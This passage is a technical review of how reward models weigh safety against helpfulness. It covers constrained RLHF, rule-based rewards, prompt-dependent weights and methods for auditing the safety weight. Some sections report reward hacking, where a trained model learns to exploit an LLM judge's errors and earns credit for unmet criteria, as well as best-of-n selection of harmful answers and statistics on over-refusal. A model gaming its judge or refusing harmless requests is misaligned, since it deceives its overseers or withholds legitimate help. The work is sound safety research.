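This result favours the multiplier, but a fixed weight could in theory do as well. The best model under a limit on average harm is also the best model for some fixed weight, the value at which λ settles. The multiplier's practical advantage is that the developer chooses a limit on harm instead of a weight. Training then finds the weight and can change it as the model becomes safer.

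A limit on the average cost is also weaker than a veto on individual responses. If 95 responses have a cost of −2 and five have a cost of 10, the average is −1.4, which satisfies a limit of zero despite the five very harmful responses. The paper first states the goal as a limit on every response, then switches to the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the stricter version. The limit is only as reliable as the cost model, which correctly classified about 85% of responses as safe or unsafe in the last two rounds.

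### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Mu and colleagues used rules to replace most of the human safety labels that had caused them trouble. They kept a reward model trained only on helpfulness and added a second part to its score:

total reward = R(helpfulness) + Σ wᵢφᵢ

Most of the features φᵢ are a language model's estimates of the probability that a simple statement about the response is true, for instance that it refuses, judges the user or contains forbidden content. The rules depend on the request. A request for criminal advice calls for a brief refusal, one from a user in distress for a sympathetic refusal, and a harmless request for an answer.

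The researchers fitted the weights wᵢ with artificial examples. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a language model wrote four responses, and the rules determined their order. For a request that calls for a refusal, these were typically an ideal refusal, two flawed ones and a response with the forbidden content. The fit minimises

max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse response − total reward of the better response)

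averaged over all pairs. A pair stops contributing once the better response leads by a full point. If the helpfulness model gives a forbidden answer 5 points and a refusal 2, the rules must therefore add at least 4 points to the refusal's side. The weights become as large as they need to be to overcome the helpfulness model's preference on these examples, whereas a regression on existing verdicts, including the reweighting of LLM judges by Cao and colleagues, reproduces whatever priorities the labels contain.

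The table compares three versions of a large language model. The first two columns of results come from human evaluators. WildChat supplies unsafe prompts from real users, and XSTest supplies harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

| Training signal | No forbidden content | Harmless requests not refused | No forbidden content, WildChat | Harmless requests not refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
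| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% | 99.5% |
| Human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% | 99.5% |

The model trained with rule-based rewards kept nearly all of the helpfulness that the model trained on human labels lost, but it was less safe. On WildChat, about 4% of its responses contained forbidden content, compared with 0.2% for the model trained on human labels. Whether the added helpfulness justifies this difference depends on how bad the forbidden content is, which the percentages don't measure. The WildChat and XSTest figures in the table also rely on the same kind of automatic statements that produced the training signal. The human evaluators didn't know which model had written a response, but they were members of the research team.

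Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand. They gave 1 point for an ideal response, −1 for forbidden content and values in between for other flaws, then repeated the training with all the weights multiplied by ten. These models are smaller than those in the previous table. (The column heads in the paper's own table appear to have changed places, so the order here follows its text.)

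| Weights in the smaller model | No forbidden content | Harmless requests not refused | Refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules, helpfulness only | 84.9% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Set by hand | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Set by hand, ten times larger | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |
| Fitted | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |

Comparing the two hand-set versions is the most direct test of what a larger weight does, because only the weights differ. Multiplying them by ten made the model slightly safer. It may also have made the model refuse more harmless requests, but that difference of 2.6 points could be due to chance. The style of refusals changed far more. The smaller weights already deterred most forbidden content, but they were not enough to get refusals worded as the rules required.

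### Weights that depend on the prompt

Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pragma-VL*, train a reward model to adjust the balance between helpfulness and safety for each prompt. Their method is for language models that also accept images, where the accompanying picture can make a harmless question dangerous.

To set the weights, GPT-4o rates each response from −2 to 2 on helpfulness and on harmlessness, then picks one of five pairs of weights, such as 1 and 0 for a query on which only helpfulness matters or 0.5 and 0.5 for a neutral one. It repeats this process five times. If its ratings are more consistent on one criterion, the final weights shift toward that criterion by a random amount, which tends to be larger when the difference in consistency is larger. Like ENCORE, this method gives less weight to a criterion with scattered ratings. It has the same weakness, because ratings of harmlessness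 may be scattered in a hard case where harm matters a great deal.

The reward model learns to predict the two ratings and the weighted total together. On pairs whose labelled scores differ by at least two points, its total ranked the responses in the same order as GPT-4o's labels 96.3% of the time, compared with 79.1% for a model trained on the total alone. This agreement shows that the reward model learned the weights, but not that the weights are right.

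The table shows win rates against the original model for the language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on two benchmarks, BeaverTails-V and SPA-VL. The last column is the success rate of attempts to trick the model into giving harmful answers. The constraint method is Safe RLHF-V, a version of Safe RLHF for images, which the researchers reproduced with their own reward models.

| Training | BeaverTails-V, helpful | BeaverTails-V, harmless | SPA-VL, helpful | SPA-VL, harmless | Successful attacks |
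|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 48.8% |
| Constraint | 46.9% | 57.7% | 45.1% | 61.5% | 43.2% |
| Prompt-dependent reward only | 58.5% | 65.1% | 67.6% | 53.0% | 38.8% |
| Full Pragma-VL | 62.7% | 67.9% | 87.2% | 87.9% | 31.7% |

The full method scores best in every column and is no less helpful than the original model. But it includes preparatory training in recognising risks in images. Without that training, the prompt-dependent reward still scores better than the constraint in four columns but worse on harmlessness in SPA-VL. GPT-4o both wrote the training labels and judged the win rates, which may also have helped.

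Wen and colleagues attribute their gains partly to prompt-dependent weights. This is plausible, but their main experiments don't use the same reward model to train one language model with prompt-dependent weights and another with fixed weights. Their results therefore can't separate the effect of these weights from the effects of the new data, the joint training of the ratings and the different learning algorithm.

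### Strictness set by a written policy

Safety requirements also differ between products. A film studio may allow violent scenes that a language-learning app would not. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model that takes a written safety policy and the conversation as input and outputs the probability that the response complies. A developer can make the reward model stricter by editing the policy.

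The researchers trained it by having a language model rewrite each safety rule in stricter and more lenient versions. They kept a pair only if the stricter version reliably flagged the conversations that the lenient one flagged. The conversations came from existing datasets. The training aims to make the same response score lower under the stricter rule, which also teaches the model to distinguish severe violations from borderline ones.

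The policy only partly determines the model's scores. Under a strict policy, the model flagged 84% of responses that violated one rule. With that rule deleted, it still flagged about 72%. The rate fell to about 14% only when the policy explicitly allowed such content. The model seems to apply a default standard to content the policy doesn't mention.

Jiang and colleagues then used the model in reinforcement learning and multiplied its safety score by a separate helpfulness score instead of adding the two. Suppose a harmful answer has a safety score of 0.05 and a helpfulness score of 5, and a refusal scores 1 on both. Adding helpfulness to twice the safety score gives the harmful answer 5.1 and the refusal 3. Multiplying the scores gives 0.25 and 1, so the refusal ranks higher. With multiplication, a response with almost no safety can hardly make up for it with helpfulness. A plain weighted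 sum lacks this product term, which is needed when raters treat harm as a veto.

The researchers trained the language model Mistral 7B for five policies. The table shows average results for their online method, in which the model keeps producing new responses during training. LlamaGuard is a model built to detect unsafe content, and Llama 3.1 8B is a general language model that received the policy as an instruction.

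| Source of the safety score | Safety | Helpfulness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 3 8B | 0.73 | 4.44 | 3.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.90 | 3.61 | 3.28 |
| Configurable reward model | 0.81 | 4.80 | 3.87 |

(The paper prints identical LlamaGuard results for two of the five policies, so one of them may be a mistake.)

The configurable model has the best combined score under all five policies because it is more helpful, but it is less safe than Llama 3.1 8B under every one. The combined score is a product of safety and helpfulness, so greater helpfulness can make up for lower safety, and an organisation that cares mainly about violations might prefer Llama 3.1 8B. With an offline method, which trains on a fixed set of responses, the difference in safety disappears (0.88 against 0.87) and the configurable model's lead in helpfulness shrinks (4.30 against 4.12). The balance between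 safety and helpfulness therefore depends on the training algorithm as well as on the safety model.

All the models in this comparison used the product, so the experiment doesn't show that multiplying works better than adding.

### A constant weight, a prompt-dependent weight or a constraint

A constant weight is the easiest to understand and check because the same number applies everywhere. In the Safe RLHF experiments, weights of 1 and 2 improved both helpfulness and harmlessness, so a well-chosen constant can work. But a developer has to find it by trial, and the right value changes with the scale of the two scores. A constant also treats every prompt the same way. A penalty large enough to stop a very useful answer to a dangerous request may be needlessly large for a medical question, where refusing is the safest response but a helpful answer carries only a small risk.

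Making the weight depend on the prompt addresses over-refusal directly. Rule-based rewards are the best evidence for this, since they apply different rules to harmless and dangerous requests and preserved far more helpfulness than human labels did. But the system must first recognise which kind of request it has. People agreed with OpenAI's automatic labels on 85% of the prompts those labels marked as harmless. For the other 15%, the system rewards an answer where people thought a refusal was right. Weights chosen from the prompt alone, as in ArmoRM, also can't react to a harmful answer to an innocent question.

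The case for a constraint is that developers can more easily say how much harm they will accept than how much helpfulness a unit of harm is worth. Safe RLHF's constraint outperformed seven constant weights under the same idea of reward and cost, and this is the cleanest comparison available. *Pragma-VL* reports better results than a constraint, but it differs in too many other ways to be strong evidence against constraints. A constraint on average cost still allows rare, severe harms, and with a constraint alone, only the reward for helpfulness discourages over-refusal.

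For severe harm, a constraint is the better choice, preferably one that applies to each response and not just to the average. It doesn't require anyone to find the right trade-off between safety and capability, and no amount of relevance or good writing should make up for detailed instructions for violence. For harmless or borderline requests, which are much more common, there is stronger evidence for rules or weights that depend on the prompt, because they can penalise unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers. A constant weight is adequate if the prompts are similar and the possible harms are mild. None of these experiments tests a constraint together with prompt-dependent rules, although a developer could combine them.

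## How to audit the weight given to safety

To audit a reward or quality model, an analyst estimates how much its score depends on harmlessness and compares the result with what the developer intended. A single coefficient is rarely enough, because it changes with the data, the ratings and the method. The steps below work for any model that outputs a number, and most also work for an LLM judge that only picks a winner.

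### State the intended trade-off

Suppose a fitted model combines relevance and harmlessness, each rated from 0 to 4, with coefficients of 0.8 and 0.2. (The numbers are invented.) A fall in harmlessness from 4 to 0 costs 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 points, and one extra point of relevance earns them back. The most harmful answer on the scale therefore ties with a perfectly harmless one that is a single point less relevant. In general,

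relevance needed = (harmlessness coefficient / relevance coefficient) × fall in harmlessness

A safety coefficient of 0.2 is plainly too small for a chatbot that receives dangerous requests. This is easier to see when the coefficient is stated as an exchange rate between safety and capability.

Before seeing the fitted weights, the developer should write down how much loss of safety a gain in capability may offset. One possible rule is that no gain in relevance can make up for a fall in harmlessness from 4 to 0. Relevance can rise by at most four points, so a weighted sum satisfies this rule only if harmlessness has the larger coefficient. If the rule also covers a fall from 4 to 2, the harmlessness coefficient must be more than twice as large. If several capability criteria can rise together, the harmlessness coefficient must meet these conditions against the sum of their coefficients.

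A coefficient that large also penalizes minor lapses heavily, so a developer may prefer to multiply the scores, as Jiang and colleagues did. The reward in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* is also a product, of helpfulness and safety scores between 0 and 1. A moderately harmful answer can still score as well as a safe one, because safety 0.5 and helpfulness 1 give the same product as safety 1 and helpfulness 0.5. For rubrics, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes grouping criteria so that a response earns credit only if it meets every criterion in the group.

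### Build a test set with enough harm

The number of responses an audit needs depends on how many of them are harmful. If harm is a yes-or-no rating, independent of the other criteria, and the overall scores have noise with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of its coefficient is about

1 / √[n × p × (1 − p)]

where n is the number of responses and p the share that is harmful. A standard error of 0.1 takes about 10,100 responses if 1% are harmful, 625 if 20% are, and 400 if half are. When adding harmful responses, the analyst should not select them by their overall scores, which would bias the coefficient, and should still calculate safety's share of the variance on ordinary data.

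The test set also needs pairs in which safety and relevance conflict. For each dangerous prompt, the analyst can pair a safe response with harmful ones that are one, two, three and four points more relevant, and record the gap at which the model starts to score the harmful response higher. With the invented coefficients, that gap is one point. This method estimates the exchange rate between safety and relevance without assuming a weighted sum. The analyst can use separate sets for privacy, social bias and violence to check whether the rate differs between them, and harmless prompts paired with needless refusals to check whether the model also penalises over-refusal.

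### Check the safety ratings against human labels

If an LLM judge supplies the harmlessness ratings, people should label a sample of the same responses without seeing the judge's ratings or the overall scores. At least two people should label each response, because how often they agree limits how closely any judge can match them. The sample should include many responses that the judge rated harmful and some that it rated harmless.

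Overall agreement with accurate labels is a poor test of a judge when harm is rare. If 2% of responses are harmful, a judge that labels every response harmless matches the accurate labels 98% of the time. The analyst should instead count how many harmful responses and how many harmless ones the judge flags as harmful.

A judge's misses and false alarms both affect the fitted weight. Suppose a judge catches 80% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and real harm lowers the overall score by three points. The average fitted penalty is 2.25 if 20% of responses are harmful, but only 0.73 if 2% are, because three-quarters of flagged responses are then harmless.

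Human labels can also expose systematic errors. *MetaRubric* (2026) identifies "vacuous credit", where a judge gives a high score for empty assurances or generic safety advice even though the required content is missing. A harmful answer could similarly score higher if it ends with "please stay safe".

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) classified 53,447 cases in which an LLM judge marked a criterion as met and three stronger models all disagreed. The judge had accepted a response that met only part of the criterion in 36% of cases, credited something the response never stated in 35%, and matched the criterion too loosely in 29%. A harmlessness rubric that also covers privacy and bias, like that of Sprejer and colleagues, invites the first error, so it is safer to rate the three separately.

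### Fit the weights

The analyst can now regress the overall score on the criteria or, for comparisons, run a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' criterion scores. Responses to the same prompt tend to be similar, so the analyst should calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole prompts. The exchange rate should have an interval too. For example, if the harmlessness coefficient lies between 0.05 and 0.35 and the relevance coefficient is known to be 0.8, it takes between 0.25 and 1.75 points of relevance to offset a fall in harmlessness from 4 to 0.

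A collinearity check measures how far the other criteria already predict harmlessness. The analyst regresses harmlessness on them and calculates the variance inflation factor,

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

Correlation with the other criteria multiplies the standard error of the harmlessness coefficient by the square root of the variance inflation factor, so an R² of 0.81 more than doubles it. If the factor is high, adding conflict pairs is better than dropping the correlated criterion, because the coefficients of the remaining criteria would absorb its effect.

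To check whether low harmlessness acts as a veto, the analyst should also run the regression with added terms for the product of harmlessness and each capability criterion. If these terms improve predictions, the model does not trade harmlessness against capability at a constant rate.

### Choose a measure of importance

Analysts often summarise a fitted model by ranking its criteria, but the common measures answer different questions.

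| Measure | What it estimates | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | Change in the score per point of the criterion, with the others fixed | Noisy ratings shrink it, and it averages over mild and severe harm |
| P-value | How surprising the estimate would be if there were no effect | Large samples make trivial effects significant, and rare harm can seem insignificant |
| Permutation importance | Rise in prediction error after shuffling the criterion's ratings | It is small if harm is rare |
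| Shapley value or dominance analysis | Average gain in R² from adding the criterion | It can credit a criterion that the model ignores |
| Partial dependence | Average prediction at each level of the criterion | Opposite effects cancel, and some combinations of criteria never occur |
| Counterfactual rewriting | Change in the score after editing the response | The edit may change other qualities |

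Permutation importance measures how much the error in predicting the score rises when one criterion's ratings are shuffled among the responses. In a weighted sum with independent criteria, the mean squared error rises by twice the squared coefficient times the criterion's variance. Suppose the coefficients are again 0.8 for relevance and 0.2 for harmlessness, relevance has a variance of 1, and 5% of responses have a harmlessness of 0 while the rest have 4. Shuffling relevance raises the error by 1.28 and shuffling harmlessness raises it by 0.06, so relevance seems 21 times as important. If half of the responses had a harmlessness of 0, the ratio would be 4, even though the exchange rate between the two criteria would be the same.

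Shapley values divide the R² of a regression among its criteria. The analyst adds the criteria one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one raises R². Dominance analysis uses the same average, and also checks whether one criterion adds more than another in every combination. Suppose a model bases its score only on relevance, which has a correlation of 0.6 with harmlessness. Harmlessness explains 36% of the variance in the score if it is added first and nothing if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 18%. A developer might mistake that 18% for weight the model gives to safety.

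The coefficient and counterfactual rewriting are the most useful measures of the exchange rate between safety and capability. Permutation importance and Shapley values are better for finding which criteria explain the differences between ordinary responses.

### Rewrite responses to change one criterion

A regression controls only for the qualities that someone has rated. An auditor can instead edit a response and score it again, which doesn't require a complete list of qualities. *Style Outweighs Substance* does this by planting faults in responses. But the edit must change only one quality, which is hard to guarantee when a language model does the editing.

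Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for imperfect edits by rewriting each response twice. To measure the effect of harmlessness on a harmless response, the analyst would ask a language model to make it harmful and change nothing else, then ask it to make the result harmless again. The estimate is

effect = score of the second rewrite − score of the first rewrite

The formula doesn't include the original response. For a harmful response, the method reverses the order of the rewrites and the sign of the difference. It then averages the effects over all responses.

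An example from the paper shows why rewriting twice helps. Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured whether the opening letter affected a reward model's scores. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also fixed the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points. A second rewrite restored the opening vowel but not the typos, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites therefore correctly shows that the opening vowel has no effect.

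As Reber and colleagues added more typos, the estimates from single rewrites and from a plain comparison of averages fell further below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero. On real reward models, the plain comparison gave much larger effects than double rewriting for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Producing both rewrites for 25,000 film reviews costs about $60.

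The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that unintended changes follow the same distribution in both directions of rewriting, and that their effect on the score adds to the effect of the chosen attribute. Rewrites that change harmlessness may violate both assumptions. A model that makes a dangerous answer safe will often remove detail, and one that makes a safe answer dangerous will often add it. The second rewrite restores the detail that the first removed, so the two rewrites still differ in detail as well as harm. The additivity assumption fails if the reward model scores good writing higher only when an answer is safe.

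An analyst can limit these problems by having people rate both rewrites on relevance, detail and tone, and discarding pairs that differ on anything but harm. Many language models refuse to write harmful versions, so people may have to write some of them. The effect is worth reporting separately for responses that began as harmless and those that began as harmful, because Reber and colleagues find that such averages can differ substantially. Repeating the exercise for relevance gives a second effect, and the ratio of the two effects is another estimate of the exchange rate.

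### Test whether the preference survives small changes

A reward model may prefer the safe response only while the wording stays close to its training data. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, present a statistical test for this. It works as follows:

1. For each labelled pair, the Bradley-Terry formula converts the two scores into the model's confidence in the better response.
2. The auditor changes the prompt or the responses in a way that should not affect which one is better, then calculates the confidence again.
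3. The effect size is the average drop in confidence divided by the standard deviation of the drops.
4. To get a p-value, the auditor randomly reverses the sign of each pair's drop many times and counts how often the resulting statistic is at least as large as the real one.
5. A correction for multiple tests limits the expected share of false alarms among the weaknesses found.

The fourth step is based on the idea that confidence is as likely to rise as to fall if the change has no systematic effect. The test doesn't require the drops to be normally distributed, and Zang and colleagues found that they often aren't.

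One study tested 26 reward models with ten kinds of change, five to the prompt (such as typos or an irrelevant web link) and five to the responses (such as synonyms, added length, Markdown formatting or translation). On RM-Bench, the models were mostly stable for maths and code but fragile for chat and for both kinds of safety prompt. FsfairX, for example, was very stable on code but had significant weaknesses on safety. The safety pairs in RewardBench 2 exposed more weaknesses than those in RM-Bench, so a model that passes on one benchmark may fail on another.

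Reward models that were sensitive to changes in the prompt also tended to be sensitive to changes in the responses. The rank correlation was 0.90 on harmful prompts that call for a refusal and 0.65 on harmless ones that call for an answer. In a separate experiment on general chat, Zang and colleagues trained language models with ten of the reward models, using both clean and altered data. Language models trained with more fragile reward models tended to do worse with altered data (rank correlation −0.88). They did not repeat this experiment for safety.

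A significant drop does not always indicate a fault. Translating a response into a language the user didn't ask for makes it less useful, and lengthening an answer to a dangerous question may make it more harmful. The confidence measure can also hide large changes. A two-point fall in a safe response's lead barely changes confidence if the lead starts at nine points, but lowers it from 73% to 27% if the lead starts at one.

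*Reward Auditor* measures stability, not the weight given to safety, so a model with a tiny but constant penalty for harm could pass. To make the test more relevant to the exchange rate between safety and other qualities, an auditor could take conflict pairs, improve only the style of the harmful response, and apply the same test to the difference in scores. A significant drop in the safe response's lead would mean that style can offset harm. The method needs continuous scores, so it poorly suits judges that only pick a winner.

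### Repeat the audit

To check that the weights hold on new data, the analyst should split the data by prompt, keeping all answers to the same prompt together, and fit the weights to each part separately. Large differences between the parts mean that the estimates are too noisy to use. Differences between prompt types may not be noise, because the right weight on a refusal depends on the prompt.

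The ratings should come from more than one judge, preferably from different model families. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the judge used in training and a stronger judge from another family both grade each response. The paper measures, among other things, the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met and the stronger judge rejects. Calculating this share for harmlessness alone would show how much harm the training judge misses.

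This check has to be repeated after training, because a language model can learn to exploit a judge's errors. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. At regular intervals, they looked at the criteria the model had just begun to get credit for. The share of these that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% early in training to 65% at the end. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

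### Test selection from many answers

Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, can reveal that a reward model gives safety too little weight even when average scores don't show it. Suppose that 2% of a language model's answers to a dangerous prompt comply fully, with a relevance of 4 and a harmlessness of 0, and the rest offer a safe alternative, with a relevance of 2 and a harmlessness of 4. If the reward is 0.8 times relevance plus 0.2 times harmlessness, the harmful answers score 3.2 and the safe ones 2.4. Best-of-n sampling then selects a harmful answer whenever the sample contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

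In the last column of the table, the language model can do better. Another 1% of its answers are safe and have a relevance of 3.5, which gives them a score of 3.6.

| Answers sampled | Chance of selecting a harmful answer | Same, if 1% of answers are safe and highly relevant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 8% | 8% |
| 16 | 28% | 24% |
| 64 | 73% | 38% |
| 256 | 99% | 8% |

With equal coefficients of 0.5, the safe alternative would score 3 and the harmful answer 2. A harmful answer would win only if every answer in the sample was harmful. The last column shows that selection favours whichever kind of answer reaches the highest scores, so a poor exchange rate does less damage if the language model can produce answers that are both safe and very relevant.

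In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) ran this kind of test on 714 harmful prompts. They sampled 256 answers to each from Qwen2.5-7B, removed those that the safety filter Llama Guard 3 rejected, and used a reward model to choose among the rest. A separate classifier then labeled each chosen answer as harmful or not.

| Reward model | Harmful choices, n = 1 | Harmful choices, n = 256 |
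|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 9.1% | 6.8% |

Both reward models scored the same answers, so the difference in results comes from how they rank them. At n = 256, the filter left no safe answer in 1.6% of cases with either model. A harmful answer outscored every safe one in 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork. Beaver is the helpfulness model from *Safe RLHF*, used here without its cost model, so its higher rate is not surprising.

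Wachi and colleagues also prove that even a filter that rarely makes mistakes may not be enough. If the harmful answers it misses can score higher than any safe answer, the chance of choosing a harmful answer approaches 100% as n grows. Skywork's result at 256 answers therefore may not hold for larger samples.

An auditor can sample a large pool of answers once and reuse it for every value of n. Comparing the answers the score selects with random choices from the same pool shows how much harm the score adds. Average quality is not a substitute for this comparison. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) reports an experiment on 1,000 film-review prompts in which average true quality improved as n rose from 1 to 32, but the number of unacceptable responses that the system rated as good rose from 104 to 210.

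### Optimising a score that leaves something out

Selection and training can both reduce a quality that the score omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this with people who value several attributes and an optimiser whose score is based on only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources. In the model, if the optimiser settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the optimiser could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise the score.

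One of their examples is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. People value the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose each attribute starts at 5 and cannot fall below zero. An optimiser that maximises the sum of revenue and engagement alone raises both to 7.1 and drives the other two to zero. Its score rises from 10 to 14.1, while the sum of all four falls from 20 to 14.1.

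Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. They assume that total value can stay above a given level only while every attribute remains within some finite range. Without this assumption, unlimited gains in one attribute could make up for unlimited losses in another.

A small weight on safety protects it only partly. Suppose capability and safety both start at 5, the sum of their squares cannot exceed 50, and the score weights capability at 0.8 and safety at 0.2. Maximising the score raises capability to about 6.9 and lowers safety to about 1.7, so safety loses about two-thirds of its value even though it counts towards the score.

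The theory applies to language models only where a quality left out of the score competes with it. Safety and relevance compete on dangerous requests but need not on most other prompts. *Sotopia-RL* (2025) trained a model with a reward for achieving goals in social conversations and found it no more or less safe overall than a model trained only to imitate examples. With an ordinary system prompt, the rewarded model was less likely than the other to continue a text in a toxic way.

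Mahmoud and colleagues recently ran a test in which training worsened qualities the rubrics left out. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions, using rubrics and the better judge. Three strong LLM judges then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

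| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 without the rubric | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The rubrics gave about 90% of their weight to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to being correct or avoiding something. This fits the theory, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not change the rubrics to see whether the losses would disappear, and they trained only one model in each setting. They also did not rate harmlessness separately. Their rubrics included some safety items, but a model can satisfy those by adding a standard disclaimer.

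An audit should include answers from a language model trained with the score. Judges who have not seen the rubric should compare these answers with the original model's, and people should separately rate how harmless the answers are. If the score rises while harmlessness falls, the weight on safety is too small for that use, even if the coefficient looked acceptable on the test set.
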